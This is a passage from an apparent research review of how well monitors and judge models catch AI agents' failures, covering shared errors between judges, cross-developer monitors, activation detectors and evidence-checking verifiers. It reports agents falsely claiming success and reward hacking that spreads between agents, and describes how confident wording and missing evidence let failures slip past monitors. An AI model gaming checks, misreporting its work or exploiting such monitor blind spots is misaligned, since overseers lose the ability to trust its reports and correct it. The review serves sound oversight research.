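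It is uncertain how far this carries over to monitoring, because the judges were labelling sentences that people also disagree about, with no agent, transcript or failed task involved. A judge that sides with a reasonable minority of people is counted as wrong, so nine judges that do so appear to share an error. But ambiguity can't fully explain the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but this comparison is rough because the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable draws from the pool of answers.

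The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that, in a pool of 15 leading models, all 15 failed on the same question about 3% of the time, far more often than a standard statistical model predicts from that average. The excess remained when the pool had only one model per provider. Its exact size is uncertain because the counts are small (16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another).

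### A different kind of judge

All these judges are language models of the same general design, so a monitor that works differently might fail on different cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of permitted answers and returns a probability for each one, without writing text. The comparison judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reason before they answer. All five models graded material that people had already rated, such as essays, dialogues and chatbot replies.

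Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts from each of seven sets with graded scales. The three language models gave the same wrong verdict in 242 of 252 cases, or 96%. The expected rate was 50%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer to other items with the same question and correct answer. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. These confident errors matter most when one judge backs up another, because a system would normally ask for a second opinion only when the first judge is unsure. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such systems and found a gain of at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when they tuned the threshold on the test data.

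Some of these shared errors may not be mistakes in the usual sense. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. If so, the judges lacked the evidence for the right verdict and made the same assumptions in its place, so better instructions would help more than a different judge.

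Models' errors overlapped less in a test closer to agent monitoring. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check whether research reports and coding agents' transcripts met specific requirements. They first removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and two groups of people independently labelled every item. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16% on the research reports and 21% on the coding transcripts. Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the requirement.

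That overlap is low, but higher than it would be if the judges erred independently. If it means the share of items both judges got wrong among those that either got wrong, then two equally accurate judges repeat about 28% of each other's errors on research reports and 34% on coding transcripts. Their overall accuracy suggests that independent judges would repeat about 5–9% and 11–15%. A second judge would therefore catch about two-thirds of the first one's errors in this setting, much better than the exam and rating studies suggest. However, these figures are for two judges reading the same work, and an agent and its monitor might overlap more or less.

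### Errors that spread through contact

The models discussed so far made their errors separately, but agents in a team also read each other's output, so one agent's failure can spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code failed and only code written to satisfy the faulty test could pass. The instructions forbade such cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

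When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single one raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

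Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

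Agents could also share a failure without contact. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of the 68 who worked alone with that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team members who didn't have it.

In these experiments, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it didn't pick up the workers' behaviour. But catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. 59 of 172 workers cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled "rejected". An operator would probably do better to remove rejected work from the shared record than to label it. The experiments don't show what happens when a monitor reads a history of accepted work before giving its verdict,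 which is when it would be most exposed to the workers' influence. They also cover only one kind of violation, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they give little evidence of how often a chain of cheating starts in practice.

### Using a monitor from another developer

If models from one family share errors, one remedy is to use a monitor from another family. The best evidence for this comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks of logic, mathematics and knowledge. The paper measured how much accuracy improves if a system keeps only the answers a verifier accepts. Verifiers improved accuracy most when the answers came from another family, less when they came from their own family, and least when they checked their own answers. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong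 answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Part of that advantage may come from which models are compared. For a strong verifier, the other families include weaker models, whose errors may be easier to spot and whose accuracy has more room to improve. Lu and colleagues average over all of them, so their result combines the effect of checking a different family with the effect of checking a model of different ability.

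Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the remedy more directly. They had 15 open models from five families judge the same true and false claims, and they counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

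Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted hardly moved, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' verdicts, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. (In both cases the verdict came from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Written verdicts had about the same error correlation.)

By the formula, switching to a monitor from another model family has only a small benefit. Suppose the agent and the monitor each accept 20% of false claims. If switching lowers the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, the share of the agent's errors that the monitor misses falls from 49% to 41%. If the operator instead uses a monitor from the same family that accepts only 10% of false claims, the miss rate falls to 32%, even with the correlation still at 0.36. A more accurate monitor from the same developer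 can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another developer.

Other results also show that models from different families make similar mistakes. In Kohli's panel, error correlations were only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family, although that study compared only a few models. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got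 wrong, though nobody has publicly stated a connection between them.

Conversely, models from the same developer can disagree. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used four OpenAI models as its main judges and had them find the step where an agent's run went wrong. The two GPT-6 models fell into one group, and the older GPT-5.5 and o3 into another. Some of the disagreement was noise, since the older models often changed their answers when asked again.

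In a small study of document and code review, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work that, according to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 57%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Planted errors are also a weak test of whether models make the same mistakes.

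Using a monitor from a different developer therefore has a modest benefit, lowering the correlation between the models' errors by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in the studies that measured it. Switching has little downside if the outside model is at least as accurate. Individual pairs of models differ by much more than this. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% for some pairs to 29% for others. An operator would learn more from testing candidate monitors on a sample of the agents' own known failures than from knowing who developed them.

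### Why models share errors

Whether a different monitor can help depends on the cause of the overlap, and none of these studies isolates it.

Faulty labels could make shared mistakes look more common than they are. When the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the exam behind the Helm figures, contain an error. Faulty questions could therefore account for as much as 43% of the errors of a model that scores 85%, but at most 13% for a model that scores 50%. This alone could make the errors of accurate models look more alike, and Kim and colleagues did not remove such questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of models' answers to flag suspicious questions, and 81% of those it flags are mislabelled or subjective,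 compared with 3% of the rest. Faulty labels can't explain all the shared mistakes, because Gorbett and colleagues still found correlations of about 0.3 on a set of simple, carefully checked statements.

Ambiguous questions explain little of the error overlap in Kohli's panel but may explain many of Jev's confident errors. Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements and found low overlap. This is consistent with ambiguity causing shared errors, but their models and tasks were also different. A proper test would have the same judges grade the same work before and after someone clarified the requirements. If ambiguity is the main cause, an operator can reduce shared errors by writing down exactly what counts as a correct result.

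Shared training data is the explanation for shared mistakes that people mention most often, and the hardest to check, since most developers don't disclose their training data. The Decider is a partial exception. It is a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and its published training code uses an OpenAI model from the same series as GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of the examples. One company's monitor can therefore be built on a second company's model and trained partly on labels from a third's. To measure how much shared data contributes to shared mistakes, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models on separate data and compare their errors.

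## Experiments in which the monitor judges by reading

The simplest monitor to set up reads the transcript, perhaps with a description of the task, and returns a verdict without querying a database or opening a file. Advani tested five language models this way on false successes. None scored above an AUROC of 0.64, while classifiers that count words scored 0.83 on one benchmark and 0.95 on another. The language models performed poorly, but the published comparison exaggerates the classifiers' lead, and the 0.95 measures something different.

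### How often agents falsely claim success

The main data are 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Agents built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, talked to a simulated customer and used tools to change bookings, orders and accounts. The benchmark scores each run by comparing the final state of the environment with the state the task required, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. By this measure, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

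Advani classified the failed runs by searching each agent's last message for certain phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an admission of failure. A failed run was a false success if its last message contained a claim and no admission. This produced 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, and left 361 runs unclassified. The patterns are crude, since "your request has been declined" would count as a claim of completion, but a person who read 200 of the classified runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels. GPT-5, given the same runs and definitions, agreed with the person on only 83.5%.

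False successes made up 45% of failures for the airline and 47% for the shop, or about one in ten of all runs for each. For the telecom company they made up only 3% of failures. There the simulated customer can check independently whether a fix has worked, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on 15 false successes from a single company. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

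AppWorld, the other benchmark, has coding agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. These agents write either "success" or "fail" into a database when they finish, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. The agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed AppWorld runs. They used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani left out two agent designs that always report success, and including them would have raised the share.

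### Five judges and six prompts

Advani tested judges on 295 tau2-bench runs, with roughly equal numbers of false successes, correct runs and honest failures. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was in that verdict, and Advani converted these answers into a suspicion score. One prompt removed the agent's last message, and another removed everything the agent had said to the customer, leaving the customer's requests, the tool calls and the results. A third told the judge to work through a checklist, and a fourth to go through the run turn by turn. For three judges, Advani also added the benchmark's task specification, which includes the list of actions that a correct run should contain. The table gives the AUROC for separating false successes from correct runs.

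| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| No last message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Tools only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| With task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

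With about 95 false successes and 105 correct runs, each of these figures has a margin of error of roughly 0.08. Most of them therefore can't be distinguished from guessing, and the differences between prompts mean little. Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 0.576 with every prompt, so it probably did better than guessing. Its top score of 0.640 is the highest of 28 results, so it would probably be a little lower if the experiment were repeated.

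The set-up may have hurt some judges' performance. The common instructions allowed only a single line with the verdict and a confidence, so GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama couldn't work through a long transcript in writing. The turn-by-turn prompt contradicted these instructions by asking for an analysis. The restriction on output can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini reason before they answer and did no better. None of the judges saw labelled examples of past failures, which an operator could easily provide.

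The judges are also old by now: the newest, Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025. The newer models in Peng and colleagues' test, discussed earlier, had error rates of about 5–15%. But they were given a specific requirement to check each time, while most of Advani's prompts asked only whether the agent had completed the customer's task. The two results therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from newer models and how much from a clearer question.

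### Do judges reward confident wording?

Advani attributes the poor scores to judges treating a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. Part of the evidence is that judges rated honest failures as more suspicious than false successes in all 25 combinations of judge and basic prompt. For three of the judges, the average gap was between 0.27 and 0.36 on a suspicion scale from 0 to 1.

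The gap in the judges' confidence is weaker evidence against them than it appears. An agent that writes "I'm unable to process this refund" has told the judge that the run failed, so even a good judge should be surer of that failure than of one in a run that ends with a confident claim. Advani describes the judges as anti-correlated with the truth here, but both kinds of run failed, so a judge could be right about every run and still produce the gap.

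A small experiment in the paper's appendix tests the explanation more directly. GPT-4o rewrote the last message of 50 honest failures to confidently report success, but left the tool calls unchanged. The new wording led each of two judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, to miss a failure it had previously flagged in 11 of 45 such runs (24%).

The agent's confident wording can't explain all the misses. When Advani removed everything the agent had said, the judges still scored between 0.479 and 0.605. They were poor at working out from the remaining requests and tool calls whether the agent had done what the customer needed.

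### Classifiers that count words

The classifiers are much simpler. They count the words and word pairs in each transcript, give more weight to those that are rare in other transcripts, and learn from labelled runs which ones tend to accompany a false success. On tasks absent from the training data, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.849 and one based on decision trees reached 0.825. Advani also trained a neural network with 184 million parameters for the same purpose, and it reached 0.827. The tree-based classifier takes about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor, while a call to a judge takes about four seconds.

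These classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled runs at the same three companies, and some of what they learned may have little to do with failure. The telecom company accounts for 44% of the correct runs but only 2% of the false successes, so a rule based only on which company the customer contacted would score about 0.71. The judges couldn't benefit from this in the same way, because Advani balanced their test set by company and by agent model.

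The labels could also have helped the classifiers, since every false success had to contain a phrase claiming completion and correct runs did not have to. When Advani removed the 30 most useful words and phrases, the score fell by only 0.001. Training on everything except the last message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the last message alone. (These scores are higher because the training data included runs of the same tasks.) So the classifiers do not rely mainly on the labelling phrases, although neither check would remove differences between the companies.

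The classifiers performed much worse on a company they had not been trained on. Those trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new company raised the linear classifier's score to 0.83 but lowered the tree-based classifier's score to 0.54. An operator who wants to use such a classifier therefore needs known false successes from its own agents.

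In the rewriting experiment, GPT-4o made the 50 honest failures sound like successes, and the classifier's estimate that the run was a false success then rose above one half in 10 cases. Those alarms were correct, because a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is a false success, although Advani counts them as cases where the rewriting fooled the classifier. On this reading, the classifier detected as few as 10 of the 50 new false successes. The rewritten runs are artificial, and an operator might set the alarm threshold below one half, but the result suggests that the classifier depends heavily on how false successes usually look.

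### The review queue, recalculated

Advani also compared the two methods as triage for human reviewers. With the most suspicious 10% of runs in the review queue, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. Advani concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many across several queue sizes.

The two methods did not work on the same mix of runs, however. The paper doesn't state the base rates, but they follow from its other figures:

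$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{share of runs flagged}}{\text{recall}}$$

For the classifier, this gives 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, or about 7%, which matches the full dataset. For the judge, it gives 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or about 45%, which matches the small test set with nearly equal numbers of false successes and correct runs. Queue sizes of 5% and 20% give almost the same base rates. When 45% of all runs are false successes, a queue that holds 10% of the runs can contain at most 22% of them, so even a perfect judge could not have reached the classifier's 72%.

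If the base rate of false successes were 7% and the judge's recall and false-alarm rate at each threshold stayed the same, the judge would find about 16% of the false successes in a queue of the same size. Its precision would fall from the published 58% to about 11%.

The classifier's published recall and precision also need correcting. They imply an AUROC of at least 0.91, but its AUROC on new tasks is about 0.83, so they appear to come from the easier test, in which the classifier had already seen other runs of the same tasks. On new tasks, it would find roughly 45% of the false successes if the scores of failed and correct runs follow bell curves of equal width.

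| Reviewing the most suspicious 10% of runs | Base rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, as published | 7% | 72% | 50% |
| Judge, as published | 45% | 13% | 58% |
| Classifier on new tasks, estimated | 7% | about 45% | about 32% |
| Judge, recalculated | 7% | about 16% | about 11% |

The classifier would still find nearly three times as many false successes as the judge for the same amount of reviewing. It also scored 0.834 on the judge's test set, which supports the same conclusion, although the paper doesn't say whether the classifier had trained on any of those runs. Combining the two, with a quarter of the weight on the judge, raised the score to 0.855, so the judge added a little information that the classifier lacked.

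### What the AppWorld scores measure

On AppWorld, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 and the best classifier 0.95. Neither figure measures how well a monitor finds failures among correct runs, because the test included no correct runs. Advani gave the judges 100 false successes and 100 honest failures and asked whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was "no" for all 200 runs. A judge that gave this answer with full confidence each time would have an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

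The classifier's 0.95 likewise measures how well it separates failed runs with the status "success" from failed runs with the status "fail". An operator doesn't need a classifier for this, since the status is in the database. One of the strongest signs of an honestly reported failure was that the agent kept working after sending its final message. This may be typical of these agents, but it is little help in catching a false success.

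The judges also saw only a list of the requests the agent had sent to the apps, not what the apps had returned, and one of the three prompts left out the task too. Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.368 to 0.289 when Advani added the task, and to 0.274 with a hint that an agent can't change anything by only reading data. Advani takes these scores as evidence that judges mistake a long series of requests for a completed task. That may be true, but a score below 0.5 here only means that the judge rated honest failures as more suspicious than false successes.

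### Monitoring the agent's internal activations

Naagarajan and Streif tested a judge on runs from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and compared it with a detector that doesn't depend on text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, acted as the agent for an airline and a shop, and succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs. The judge, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), read each transcript and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the run was to have failed. It rated 640 runs at 100, including all 64 successful ones, and the other 20 at 0, although all 20 had failed.

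About 90% of the runs in this dataset failed, so a judge that calls nearly every run a failure is right about 90% of the time. To get a more informative score, Naagarajan and Streif asked for a yes-or-no verdict and measured the probability that the judge gave to "failed". The AUROC was 0.433, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.358 to 0.501, so the judge ranked the runs no better than chance. Counting the agent's steps scored 0.716, and the length of the transcript scored 0.640. However, length is an unreliable guide, because failed runs were longer than correct ones for the airline but slightly shorter for the shop.

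Their own detector uses the agent's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Just before each action, it records the 4,096 numbers in the model's last layer. From correct runs alone, it learns the average and the usual spread of each number. It then scores every step of a new run by its distance from that average:

$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

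Here h is the list of activations at that step, μ and σ are their averages and standard deviations across correct runs, and d is the number of activations in the list. A typical step scores about 1, and the whole run gets the score of its most unusual step. This method needs no examples of failures, but the operator must have a few dozen runs known to be correct and access to the model's internals. Companies that offer a model only through an interface don't normally provide that access.

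The activation detector reached an AUROC of 0.787, which fell to 0.679 after removing the effect of run length. A similar method that measured how far a run's text was from the text of correct runs scored only 0.551. That method had scored 0.805 on an earlier set of runs in which GPT-4o played the customer, but it dropped to 0.547 when an open model played the customer with the same agent. The activation detector's score hardly changed. A text monitor's good results in a simulation may therefore depend partly on how the simulated customer writes.

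The detector was much weaker on failed runs in which no tool had returned an error. Naagarajan and Streif compared 73 such runs with 62 correct runs and found an AUROC of 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. If the scores follow bell curves, the detector would catch only about 20% of these failures at a 10% false-alarm rate.

Many of the failures in the tau-bench data are hand-offs to a human, not false successes. The agent put the goal out of reach in only 66 of the 596 failed runs. In the others it stopped early, so the experiment largely tests whether a monitor can tell that an agent has given up. Two sets of arithmetic and finance questions come closer to false success, because the failures there are confident wrong answers. Across seven combinations of model and question set, the activation detector scored between 0.63 and 0.81, and in four of them it predicted failure clearly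 better than transcript length did.

### A judge that raises too many alarms

Mistral Small erred mostly by flagging correct runs. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a judge that checked whether a flight-booking assistant followed its company's rules. The judge handled four rules that are hard to check with a program. The assistant had to mention premium options, suggest a return flight where it made sense, get explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and keep internal pricing codes secret. For each case, the judge received the rule's text, the relevant part of the conversation and evidence from the tools.

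Two of the paper's authors labelled 208 cases independently and disagreed on one. They agreed that 42 of the other 207 (20%) were violations, while the judge flagged 159 (77%). The judge missed 4 of the 42 violations, a recall of 90%, but it flagged 121 of the 165 cases in which the assistant had followed the rule. At the same error rates, if 2% of cases were violations, about one flag in 40 would be correct.

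The judge had looked dependable before this check because it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when asked again, but a judge can repeat the same mistake. The errors also grew when Mishra and colleagues used the judge's verdicts to train other models, which played customers and tried to provoke violations. In one training run, the judge's reports of missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, and a program that checked the tool calls verified none of them. The simulated customers had become better at triggering the judge's mistake. An agent trained to satisfy a judge could presumably learn in the same way to commit violations that the judge misses.

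The experiment concerns broken rules rather than failed tasks, and an assistant can complete a booking correctly while breaking a rule. The paper also doesn't name the model used as the judge, and a better one might have done much better. Still, an operator can't assume that a judge will err towards passing bad runs. Advani's judges gave false successes too much credit, while the judge in *PROBE* reported violations in most of the cases it read. An operator can only tell which problem a monitor has by comparing its verdicts with ground truth.

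### Judging research proposals

Some agents do work whose quality can't be checked against a database. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers preferred the higher-scoring proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

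The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, and nearly all the models scored too close to that to rule it out. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both near 50%, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. So being good at difficult work doesn't guarantee that a model can judge it.

With 92 pairs, a score has to be more than about 10 points away from 50% before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, and the real margin is wider because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. Some of the errors may follow a pattern. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same research question, models pay too much attention to how well each one fits the question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it was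 right on only about 4 of the other 18, which is worse than chance. This can happen when a judge consistently applies a different standard from the experts.

The correct answers are also opinions about research that nobody has carried out. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. The researchers and the model might both judge differently with more time. The test therefore measures whether models share experts' judgment more than whether they can detect work that has failed.

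### Absent evidence and unused evidence

These experiments differ in whether a better reader could have found the right answer. In the tau-bench runs, a better reader often couldn't have. Some of those tasks require no change to the database, so a correct run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that the transcript doesn't contain the verdict they asked the judge for. The AppWorld judges also lacked evidence, because they couldn't see what any of the agent's requests returned.

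In Advani's test with the task specification, the judge had a list of the actions that a correct run should contain and a transcript of what the agent did. If the list includes a refund and the transcript contains no refund call, the two don't match, whatever the agent told the customer. Adding the specification to the same prompt raised the AUROC from 0.488 to 0.529 for GPT-4o and from 0.576 to 0.632 for Sonnet 4.5, but left it at 0.53 for Llama. So for most of the failures they missed with the specification, the judges seem to have had the evidence and not used it. This is slightly uncertain because Advani shortened each tool result to 300 characters when preparing transcripts for the classifiers and doesn't say whether the judges read the same shortened version. Shortening could hide a detail in a long result, but not the absence of a call.

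A judge that doesn't use the available evidence can also raise false alarms. The confirmation rule in *PROBE* applies only when the assistant changes a booking. In the final tests, the assistant made hundreds of searches but held or booked a flight only four to nine times in each set of 50 conversations. The judge still reported missing confirmations, and none of these reports in the labelled sample was a real violation. A program that looked for a booking call would have dismissed most of these alarms, which is one reason to redesign judges around evidence.

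None of the experiments shows how many misses came from mistakes that the judge shared with the agent. Advani's data could in principle show this, because Sonnet 4.5 is both an agent and a judge. Shared mistakes should make it more lenient towards its own failed runs than towards those of other models. But the judges' test set contains only about a dozen false successes from each agent, which is enough to detect only a very large difference.

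## Experiments in which the monitor checks claims against evidence

A monitor that reads a long transcript and gives a single verdict can easily miss the line that reveals a failure. Another design requires the monitor to find specific evidence for each requirement before it decides. The strongest evidence for monitors comes from one such system, Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built to check agents that do tasks in a web browser.

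### How the Universal Verifier works

Before the verifier receives anything from the run, a language model uses the task alone to write a short list of criteria and assign points to each. If the task is to find the best men's face wash according to two magazines and buy it on Amazon, the criteria are to identify the product, find it on Amazon and proceed with the purchase up to the point of commitment. An early version wrote the criteria and scored the run in one step, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

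A model then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the verifier examines the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion. A judge can overlook the important screenshot if it receives all of them at once, and may never receive it if it gets only the last few.

The verifier scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's written record of its actions and then with the screenshots as well. If the record and the screenshots conflict, it relies on the screenshots. In one run, the verifier caught an agent reporting that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2% when the page on the agent's screen showed 2.8%.

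A separate step looks for side effects that the criteria didn't anticipate. In one case, the user asked only for a comparison of shipping costs, but the agent also put the product in the shopping cart. At the end, the verifier gives one score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. If a login page blocks the agent, it may get full marks for its work even though the run counts as a failure.

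### Few misses, many false alarms

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's verdicts with human verdicts on two sets of runs. Microsoft's annotators labelled the first set, and annotators from an outside company, Browserbase, labelled the second. They also tested two older judges, from WebVoyager and WebJudge, running each with its original model and with GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses.

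| | Misses, 140 runs | False alarms, 140 runs | Misses, 106 runs | False alarms, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier missed 1% of failures in the first set and 8% in the second, while the older judges with their original models missed at least 22% and 40%, respectively. However, it raised false alarms on nearly a third of the correct runs in both sets.

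Rosset and colleagues credit the Universal Verifier's design rather than its model, because GPT-5.2 only modestly improved the older judges' overall agreement with people. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the first set, switching to GPT-5.2 raised kappa from 0.31 to 0.43 for the WebVoyager judge but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.33 for WebJudge. The Universal Verifier scored 0.64. For an operator who worries mainly about missed failures, though, the switch was a large improvement, because it cut the WebVoyager judge's misses from 45% to 10%. False alarms nearly doubled, since the gain came largely from making the judge stricter.

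On the first set, the Universal Verifier had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than either older judge with the same model, which is the clearest support for the design. On the second set, it had fewer misses but more false alarms.

The 1% figure needs some caution because the designers used the same 140 runs to develop the verifier, over 32 experiments in three weeks. The published rates also imply that only 59 of those runs had failed, so a true miss rate of a few percent could produce the same result.

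The problem with the second set is that the table uses judgments the outside annotators made after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. Measured against the judgments they made beforehand, the verifier's false-alarm rate was 62%, although its miss rate was still only 5%. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other also depends on the later judgments. With the earlier ones, kappa was 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators and 0.57 between the annotators.

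The annotators changed 34 verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. They may have deferred to the verifier, but at least some of the changes were corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator had marked the task a success because the agent had set all the filters correctly, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the results.

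A low miss rate also doesn't make every pass trustworthy. In the annotators' test, the published rates imply that the verifier passed 15 of the 106 runs and that 4 of those 15 had failed. That share was so high because about 84% of all runs had failed.

The choice of judge can also change a benchmark's results. On 594 tasks from WebVoyager, the benchmark's own judge counted 75% of one agent's runs as successes, while the Universal Verifier counted 38%. If the Universal Verifier's error rates on these tasks were the same as in the tests above, the agent's true success rate was around 50%.

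### Programs that read the application's state

Screenshots aren't always enough to check a result, because different results can look almost the same on screen. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote programs that inspect 33 desktop applications directly. Depending on the application, these programs read saved files, query the application's database or use a developer interface.

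The test of this approach covered 120 completed runs that people had also judged. A language-model judge used the same checklist as the programs. It read the agent's reasoning and actions, chose the screenshots most likely to contain evidence, and could request more. The programs matched people's verdicts on 113 runs, and the judge matched them on 95.

In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to type "alpha" in one cell and "beta" in the next, but it typed both words in the first cell. The result looks plausible in a screenshot, especially when the grid lines are faint, but a program that reads the workbook finds the second cell empty. Screenshots of terminal windows can also mislead, because the decisive error message may have scrolled out of view.

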